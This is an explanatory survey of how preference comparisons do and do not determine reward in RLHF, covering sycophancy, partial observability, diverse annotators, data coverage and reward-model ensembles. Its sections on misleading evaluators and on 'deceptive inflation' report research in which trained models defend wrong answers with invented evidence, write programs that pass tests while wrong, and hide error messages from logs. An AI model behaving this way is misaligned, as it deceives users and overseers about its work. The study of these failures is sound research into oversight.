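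If annotators compared only responses of equal length, a bias toward longer answers would not affect their labels. But the labels would also not determine how much weight the reward should give to length, so the developer would still have to choose it. To learn whether people are right to prefer longer answers, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as the judgments of experts with more time.

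### Flattery and convincing mistakes

A model is sycophantic when it tends to tell people what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched their views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In the notation above, $b$ is a bonus for agreeing with the user. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or verbose.

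Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this kind of error worse. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they knew the right answers:

- Reading: 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), along with the model's answer and its argument. Readers without a time limit had already established the right answer.
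- Programming: 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset, which had 34 tests per problem on average.

For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses. The researchers had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This resembled the work of the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

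The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
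| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

These results no longer look reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments' results might still be correct, but the figures in the table are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval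 creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive exists whenever some wrong answers gain more from $b$ than they lose in $r$.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A rushed annotator can at least see the whole response, but when a model works as an agent, the evaluator may see only a log of its work. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyzed what RLHF learns in this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

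They assume that an evaluator who sees observations $o$ forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, where $s$ is the full sequence of states. The evaluator then compares expected returns under those beliefs:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o')}[G(s')]\big).$$

If the developer applies standard RLHF to these choices, and each run always produces the same observations, the reward model will learn how good each run looks to the evaluator, and more comparisons won't correct this.

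In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. An empty log could mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never tried to install the software. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and the outcomes have the following illustrative values.

| Outcome | What the log contains | True value | Value that RLHF learns |
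|---|---|---|---|
| Success | A success message | 4 | 4 |
| Failure, error visible | An error message | −2 | −2 |
| Failure, error hidden | Nothing | −3 | −0.3 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −0.3 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an honest attempt is worth 1 on average and an attempt that hides errors is worth 0.5. The learned values are 1 for the honest attempt and 1.85 for the one that hides errors, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. The honest attempt would score higher if the user thought that more than two thirds of empty logs conceal a failure.

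Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so appears to do better. The opposite problem is overjustification, where the agent sacrifices real value so that the evaluator doesn't underestimate its work. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the user dislikes long logs. But if the user suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce a long log anyway.

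They prove that if observations are deterministic and RLHF favors a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favored policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also applies to direct preference optimization.

### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

Part of the problem is misspecification, since standard RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues therefore asked what a developer could learn by modeling the evaluator's beliefs correctly. Even with unlimited comparisons, a return function $\tilde{G}$ fits the data as well as the true one, $G$, whenever

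$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and each row of the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contains the evaluator's beliefs after one observation. The kernel $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to returns that average to zero under each of those beliefs. The matrix $\Gamma$ converts rewards for states into returns for whole runs, so $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the returns that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between the two sets the ambiguity.

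The ambiguity remains in the graphics software example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If the user considers the two cases equally likely, the comparisons determine only their average value. Values of 4 and 4 fit, but so do 10 for success with the command and −2 for success without it. A developer who picked the second pair would train the agent to hide errors, even though they had modeled the user perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

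The ambiguity can disappear even when the evaluator can't tell some runs apart, because the rewards of individual states limit which returns are possible. Suppose an agent does two jobs and the return is the sum of what each is worth. The log shows how the first job went only if the second goes well. The evaluator values a run at 5 if both jobs go well and at 2 if only the second does, so the first job is worth 3. If the second job fails, the evaluator thinks the first is equally likely to have gone well or badly, and values the run at 1.5. The two possible runs must differ by 3 and average 1.5, so they are worth 3 and 0. If returns didn't have to be sums, 10 and −7 would fit equally well.

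Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four settings, while a version that modeled the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

They also prove that when the ambiguity vanishes, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. Like the bound from Hong and colleagues, this guarantee weakens as the data come closer to leaving something undetermined. If the user in the last example rarely saw the first job's result, the comparisons would still identify its value in principle, but measuring that value would take far more of them.

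Because nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs as a list of features. They mention an early experiment in which evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If an evaluator values a grasp at 3 points, standard RLHF gives the hand 3 points for being in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can credit those points to grasping instead.

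In their model, the true return is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. The evaluator's score uses the same values but multiplies them by how strongly each feature seems to be present. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that the evaluator believes they see are varied enough to cover every combination that can occur. For example, if the evaluator always believes they see grasping and smoothness together, the scores determine only the combined value of the two features, but one grasp that seemed clumsy to the evaluator would be enough to determine the value of each.

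A developer who doesn't know the evaluator's exact list of features can use a richer model, provided it can represent every pair of returns and scores that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and for simplicity they assume that evaluators can give each observation a numerical score.

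### One reward for people who differ

The models above assume a single reward function, but annotators may want different things. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such annotators' comparisons ranks responses by Borda score, which is used in voting, if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the comparison data.

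Suppose 55% of annotators think response A is the best of three and the other 45% think it is the worst, while 90% of each group prefer B to C. A gets 55% of the vote against each of the others. B gets 45% against A and 90% against C, an average of 67.5%, so the reward model scores B above A even though most annotators prefer A. If the dataset had contained only A and B, the model would have scored A higher. These averages are Borda scores, which favor responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Whether that is desirable depends on how preferences should be combined, which can't be settled by better labeling.

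A developer might instead want the response with the highest average reward, but comparisons may not identify it. Suppose two annotators prefer A to B by 1.5 points and a third prefers B to A by 5 points. On average, B is better by 0.67 points. But the first two annotators each choose A 82% of the time and the third almost always chooses B, so A wins about 55% of the comparisons. The logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference affects the votes only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

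Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no algorithm can reliably recover annotators' average reward from comparisons if it doesn't know which annotator supplied which label. Even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited comparisons, the algorithm's error can be arbitrarily large for some pair of annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also finds that anonymous preferences aren't enough to recover the average reward, and concludes that standard RLHF and direct preference optimization can't produce the policy that maximizes it.

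### Why pairs hide different types of annotators

A developer has to know that groups with different preferences exist before deciding how to treat them. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that comparisons of two responses can't reveal whether such groups exist if each person answers only once, even with infinitely many people.

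In their model, an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the weights vary from person to person. Suppose half the annotators have weights $w$ and half have the opposite weights, $-w$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the share of people choosing the first is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(w^\top d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-w^\top d) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

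because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Every comparison splits evenly, whatever $w$ is. If half of the annotators love long answers and half hate them, they produce the same data as people who don't care about length at all.

Adding a third response can distinguish these cases. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and each step up in length raises the reward by 2 points for one group and lowers it by 2 for the other. About 44% of people will then choose the short response, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one. People who don't care about length would choose each a third of the time.

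Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 economics theorem to show that choices among three or more options can identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each person makes only one choice. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the features vary freely enough around zero. It also requires that the options people see don't depend on their preferences, and that extreme weights are rare enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for a different model of choice, in which picking the best of three options provides enough information, unlike choosing between two.

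Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. With pairs, their method predicted the opposite personalities' choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, barely better than guessing. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with each user's personality labeled reached 71% to 77%, so the method was still far from learning the types well, even though they could be identified in principle.

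Asking the same person several questions also helps. To learn how much weight one person gives each feature, a developer needs at least as many varied pairwise comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a large reward model. Learning how preferences are distributed across a population takes fewer comparisons per person. Halpern and colleagues report that two per annotator are enough under mild conditions.

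Fang and colleagues study reward models that predict both a response's average reward and how much that reward varies. Pairwise comparisons can't determine the scale of these numbers, just as they can't separate the scale of a reward from the temperature, so they add labels for whether each individual response clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1 and rewards follow a bell curve. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high bar, its average reward is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

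Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies on the four datasets mentioned earlier. Those datasets had no suitable labels, so the researchers generated labels from the scores of other reward models and language-model judges. Any bias in those scores could carry over into the new reward model.

### What a 50/50 split can mean

Saravanan and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a split vote reflects different types of people at all. They don't assume the Bradley–Terry model or any other reward function. For a given comparison, a person may prefer the first response, prefer the second, or have no preference, perhaps because they find the two incomparable. If the interface forces a choice, a person with no preference picks either response with equal probability.

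Three quantities describe the situation. The overall lean, μ, is the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. Persistent disagreement, τ, measures how much people's own average answers differ from one another, leaving out each person's random variation. The share of answers with no preference is α. Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ, because the first response wins with probability $(1 + \mu)/2$. The other two quantities can take any nonnegative values that satisfy

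$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

If the vote splits 50/50, then μ is 0, and the data fit three very different situations.

| What lies behind the split | τ | α | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise: everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Never |
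| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | Never | Never |
| Forced choices between incomparable answers | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | Always |

A developer has reason to average more labels if annotators disagree because of noise, or to personalize the model if they fall into camps with different preferences. If the answers are incomparable, the developer may have reason to ask the user for more detail. But no test based only on anonymous forced choices can reliably tell these causes apart. If two situations produce the same data, any such test must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

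Asking the same person twice reveals the camps, because their members always repeat their answers. In general, the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves equals τ/2. Repeated questions can't separate noise from incomparable answers, because both vary randomly each time a person responds. An option to abstain separates those two but can't distinguish noise from camps. Determining the amount of noise, incomparability and division into camps therefore requires both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

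Real cases will usually mix error and disagreement. Suppose 70% of people choose the first response, so μ is 0.4 and two random people disagree 42% of the time. If people contradict their own earlier answers 12% of the time, the difference is 30 percentage points and τ is 0.6. The limits above then imply that α is at most 0.24. Letting people abstain would give the exact value of α.

These calculations assume that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preferences. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will appear to have a stable preference. Persistent disagreement can also come from different readings of the instructions, so a high τ doesn't prove that people have different values. Neither repeated questions nor abstentions can show that a preference shared by all annotators, such as one for longer responses, is a bias.

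Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. Using forced choices alone was little better than chance for picking the right response to disagreement, while using repeats and abstentions together was reliable with no more than 64 of each per comparison. These results confirm the mathematics, but not that real annotators behave as the model assumes. A formal guarantee of the right decision about a single comparison, with 95% confidence, would require far more data, about 9,000 repeated pairs of answers with the values used in the simulation.

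Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give a more encouraging result for the narrower goal of ranking models by their average value to users. They assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature and answers independently each time. The simplest method needs about four times as many repeated comparisons per user and task whenever the gap between models halves. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the gap halves, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

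Existing datasets rarely contain such repeats. Most InstructGPT comparisons had one label from one contractor. Aiyer and Shao point out that a January 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and those votes could be about different prompts.

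## Coverage and responses the comparisons never reach

Repeated labels can show how people judge two particular responses, but not how they would judge responses they never see. Theorems about reward equivalence avoid this problem by assuming an observer who knows the probability of every answer to every comparison. Real datasets are much sparser. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe one of the richer ones, MultiPref, which contains 10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. They add that annotators in large-scale RLHF typically judge each pair only once.

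Under the Bradley–Terry model, a five-point reward gap explains a single vote for response A better than a one-point gap does, and a 50-point gap explains it better still. A reward model can infer a one-point gap only by pooling that label with labels on other pairs it treats as similar, which the equivalence theorems don't describe.

### Connected groups of responses

The responses to one prompt form a graph in which a line joins any two that annotators have compared. The comparisons determine the rewards only up to a separate additive constant for each connected group of responses, because no comparison links one group to another.

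If a prompt has 1,000 possible responses and annotators compare only two of them, those two form one group and each of the other 998 forms its own. Each group's rewards can shift by a separate constant without changing the fit to the comparisons, which leaves 999 free constants. Shifting all 1,000 rewards by the same amount doesn't affect the trained policy, but the remaining 998 degrees of freedom can change it.

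Han and colleagues state the condition with a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L$. Let $v_i$ be a proposed change to the reward of response $i$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that pit $i$ against $j$. Then

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

The sum is zero when the change preserves the gap in every compared pair, and then no number of labels could reveal the change. If the comparisons connect all the responses, the sum is zero only when every reward changes by the same amount.

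Even when comparisons connect all the responses, the estimates may be too imprecise to be useful. Suppose 1,000 labels cover two groups of responses, but only 10 compare a response in one group with a response in the other. If those two responses are equally good, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with about 0.06 if all 1,000 labels compared them.

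An example with three responses shows the consequences for training. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. A developer who samples two responses will miss C 81% of the time. Annotators compare A with B many times and choose A 73% of the time, so A's reward is one point higher than B's. Let the rewards of A and B be 2 and 1, and let β be 1. The reward model still has to give C a score, and every score in the table fits the labels equally well.

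| Reward given to C | Predicted preference for A over B | Probability of C after training |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 5 | 73% | 77% |

### How a reward model fills the gaps

A reward model computes every score, including C's, from the response's text, so labels on some responses affect its scores for others. Whether this helps depends on how the model generalizes.

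Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the two features. Moving from the first response to the second changes the features by the same amount as moving from the second to the third. If annotators prefer the second to the first by one point, the third must therefore be one point better than the second, although nobody has compared it with anything. Training should then raise the probability of the third response and can lower that of both responses in the data. (The weights printed in the paper, 10 and 1, would make the unseen response the worst of the three, so its discussion requires the opposite order.)

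This may explain why direct preference optimization (DPO) often makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, which did not include the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely.

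They then removed the shared features, so that each of 500 responses had its own unrelated reward, and generated comparisons among only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the labels now contained no information about those responses. The same tendency that had led DPO to the best response now moved probability toward responses of unknown quality.

For real text, nobody knows the right features. Suppose the three responses contain little, moderate and extensive detail, and a labeler prefers moderate detail to little. A model that is linear in the amount of detail predicts that extensive detail is better still. A model in which quality peaks at moderate detail fits the same label but ranks extensive detail below moderate.

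### Global coverage and coverage near the reference policy

Coverage describes how well the responses in the comparison data represent those that the trained policy will produce. Song and colleagues assume that developers sample the compared responses from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by how much more likely another policy makes any response. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy π,

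$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}},$$

where the maximum runs over all responses and all prompts that can occur. One possible policy always gives the response $y$, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. In the example with A, B and C, the constant is 10. For a language model it is enormous. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a total probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.

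The weaker condition covers only policies near the reference policy. For every policy whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon}.$$

Song and colleagues call this set of policies a KL ball. The constant $C_\varepsilon$ can't exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$, and it may be much smaller. But one response's probability can change greatly even when the KL divergence is small. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 5% and the other responses keep their relative proportions, that response becomes 50,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.5.

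Song and colleagues prove that DPO can lose at most an amount proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}$ relative to the best policy, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. For RLHF with online reinforcement learning, which samples new responses from the policy as it trains, they replace $C_{\text{glo}}$ with $C_\varepsilon$. The smaller constant suffices because online training can keep the policy inside the ball. If every learned reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, then

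$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

With rewards between −5 and 5 and β at 0.1, this limit is 100. A policy that always gave the 100-token response above would have a KL divergence of about 69, so it would be inside the ball. The theorem shows a difference between the two methods, but with numbers like these its guarantee for RLHF is also too weak to be reassuring.

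### How offline training can fail

DPO trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling from the policy. Song and colleagues show with a counterexample that DPO can fail without global coverage, even if its implied rewards are almost exactly right on the responses the data cover.

1. There are three responses, and the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose it produces each of the others half the time, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1.
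2. The best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0%.
3. Now lower the implied rewards of the first two responses by 0.1 each. This multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, so they fall to about 66% and 24%.
4. The probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 10% goes to the third response.
5. The reference probability of that response is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

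Even if the implied rewards were off by only 0.01, about 1% of the probability would go to the third response and the divergence would still be infinite.

The mistake doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the compared responses, relative to the reference policy. Probabilities of 7.3%, 2.7% and 90% would give the same loss as the best policy. Online RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy itself produces. Any chance of producing the third response would make the penalty infinite, so the policy learns to avoid it as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. RLHF could also fail if the reward model could give the third response an infinite score, but Song and colleagues consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

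The counterexample proves that a bad policy can satisfy the conditions, not that training will produce one. A language model also gives almost every response some probability. If the third response had a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty in the example would be about 1.1 points instead of infinite. The value in the example falls because of the penalty, whatever the third response's true reward, but the practical danger is that the policy starts producing responses that nobody has judged.

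Song and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no new labels. Their method, hybrid preference optimization, adds a KL penalty to the usual DPO loss, computed on responses sampled from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model half that size. The larger model's KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The method added only this penalty, so the gains support their explanation. It still performed worse than online RLHF, so the lack of this penalty in DPO probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

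### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

A penalty on distance from the reference policy treats all departures alike, whether or not the data support them. Another approach is to distrust reward estimates that rest on little evidence. Maximum likelihood picks the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, while a pessimistic method chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across a set of plausible reward functions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that a policy based on plain maximum likelihood can fail where one based on a pessimistic estimate succeeds.

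Suppose annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and choose A 731 times. They compare C with B once and choose C. The maximum likelihood estimate puts A one point above B, but it puts C as far above B as the model allows, because a larger gap always makes C's single win more probable. A policy trained on this estimate will favor C.

A pessimistic developer would choose A, because they judge each response by the lowest reward it could plausibly have. The evidence for A is strong enough that its advantage over B is unlikely to be less than about 0.9 points. But C could be 2.9 points worse than B and still win a single comparison against B 5% of the time.

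The problem gets worse with more candidates. If 100 responses are all exactly as good as B and annotators compare each one with B once, about 50 will win by luck. Maximum likelihood will rank all of those above A. Training then concentrates on the responses whose rewards are most overestimated.

Pessimism also requires the data to cover only the responses that the best policy would give, because it penalizes responses with poor evidence. Song and colleagues say that Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee of this kind, but that the method is computationally intractable and hard to apply to language models. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't match the guarantee, because a small KL divergence still allows very large changes in a response's probability.

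Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested a form of caution that takes less compute. They scored each response with ten reward models and multiplied the penalty for making a response more likely by the variance of its scores. They trained GPT-2 80 times with this method and 80 times with an ordinary penalty, then judged the results with a larger reward model. With the new method, 5% of the policies did worse than the reference policy, compared with 29% with the ordinary penalty. The average rewards were statistically indistinguishable.

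All of these methods depend on recognizing uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that an uncertainty set calculated from the number and choice of comparisons captures only part of it. Two reward models can also generalize differently because their underlying language models learned different things from general text during pretraining.

### Twenty-five reward models trained on the same comparisons

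Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured how much this matters. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in random seed, which determined the model's starting values and which sample of the general text it trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

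For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation, the reward models learned from human comparisons. The third task was writing summaries consistent with a news article, and its reward models learned from labels on individual examples.

The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind as their training data. On the factual consistency task, average accuracy ranged from 86.7% for the smallest models to 91.3% for the largest, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. For the other tasks, the researchers also had a policy generate 16 responses to each prompt and checked how often two reward models gave the highest score to the same response.

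| Task and size | Accuracy on held-out comparisons (± standard deviation) | Same top choice, shared pretraining | Same top choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Helpful replies, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
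| Helpful replies, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Helpful replies, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best response more than half the time, and larger models did not consistently agree more. Random choices would have agreed about 6% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that models score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but disagree on other data.

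Some of the disagreement has causes other than unfamiliar responses. When the same models chose between only two responses, those with different pretraining agreed about 80% of the time. Agreeing on the best of 16 is harder when several are nearly tied. Two models that are each 70% accurate can also be right about different comparisons. The top-choice figures alone therefore don't show how much harm the disagreement would do.

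On Reddit summaries, the largest reward models gave a single response an average score of 0.67. When one of them picked the best of 64 responses, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88, but models with different pretraining gave the same choice 2.35. By their scores, the improvement was only about three quarters as large as it appeared. By the scores of models that shared the first model's pretraining, it was about 89% as large, so those models were a less independent check.

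Eisenstein and colleagues also sampled responses at regular intervals during RLHF and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. The policy was moving toward responses on which the preference comparisons provided less guidance.

### What ensembles correct and what they share

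If reward models make different errors, combining them should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and tried several rules for combining their scores, including the average, the median, the minimum, and the average minus the standard deviation.

They first had to deal with offsets that depend only on the prompt, which are harmless when there is only one reward model. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, while another gives them −8 and −7. The second model's rewards are lower only because of its offset, but taking the minimum would always select them and ignore the first model's. To prevent this, the researchers added a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the rewards for each pair of responses toward zero.

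Ensembles that averaged the scores of 3-billion-parameter reward models helped, and they helped more when their members had different pretraining. The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Reward used to choose | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
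| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was used to evaluate, so it might share their errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2's ratings also favored ensembles, but after RLHF they showed more cases in which stronger training had made the responses worse.

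Some errors survived the ensemble because all five reward models made them. In the comparison data for helpful replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After RLHF, the share rose to about half for policies trained with three of the five individual reward models, and for the policy trained with the ensemble. On Reddit summaries, training with the ensemble doubled both the average summary length and the length of the longest passage copied from the post. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that contains less has fewer chances to be wrong.

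Disagreement between reward models is therefore good evidence that the comparisons don't fully determine the reward, but agreement is only weak evidence that they do. The five models had the same architecture, the same kind of pretraining text and the same labels, so they could all make the same errors when extrapolating. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where RLHF can take the policy.

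Banerjee and colleagues later found large disagreements among ten reward models they had trained on about 50,000 comparisons. They also checked whether the models differed only by harmless offsets, in which case all ten would assign the same gap between the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt. The gaps varied substantially on all four test sets, which covered ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

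However, the ten models shared one frozen language model and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights. Fitting that layer alone is a logistic regression. If the comparisons covered all 2,048 directions and no set of weights classified every pair perfectly, enough training would bring all ten models to the same solution. The variation could therefore come from poor coverage or from stopping early, since the researchers trained the ten layers together for only half a pass through the data. The experiment confirms that reward models trained on the same labels can differ in ways that affect a policy, but it is weaker evidence than the Google study about what causes those differences.

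### Choosing which pairs to compare

A language model can write another response for almost nothing, while a human label is expensive. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating many responses to each prompt and asking annotators to compare only the most informative pairs. They prove that, with $n$ labels and enough data, the amount by which a DPO policy falls short of the best policy is at most proportional to

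$$\frac{1}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, averaged over the possible rewards. The matrix $I$ measures how strongly the policy depends on each direction in its parameters. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each direction, and the dagger denotes a form of inverse. The loss is large when the policy depends heavily on something that the comparisons barely test.

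Suppose only two features of a response matter, and the policy is nine times as sensitive to accuracy as to tone. If a share $p$ of the pairs differ by one unit in accuracy and the rest differ by one unit in tone, the trace is proportional to $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20. The best split has three quarters of the pairs differ in accuracy and gives 16, so it needs 20% fewer labels for the same guarantee. If all the pairs differed only in accuracy, the labels would not determine the weight on tone.

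The best choice of pairs depends on the policy the developer hasn't trained yet. Han and colleagues use the reference policy as a substitute and prove that this increases the bound by at most a constant factor, which depends on the distance between the two policies. In simulations, the substitute did almost as well as knowing the best policy. Comparing the reference policy's most frequent responses did poorly, even though ordinary sampling favors them.

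They also tested the method on language models. With only 175 labeled comparisons of movie reviews, using the method to choose the pairs improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. On a public dataset of 160,800 conversation comparisons, models trained on the 50% or 60% of pairs chosen by the method beat models trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

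The theory assumes that the chosen pairs provide some information about every direction that comparisons could reveal. It therefore explains how to use labels efficiently once coverage is adequate, but doesn't explain how to detect a direction in which the candidates don't vary. The candidates all come from the reference policy, so the pool will probably lack responses that this policy almost never produces. Han and colleagues cite several methods that instead choose pairs during training, when the policy has begun to produce other responses.

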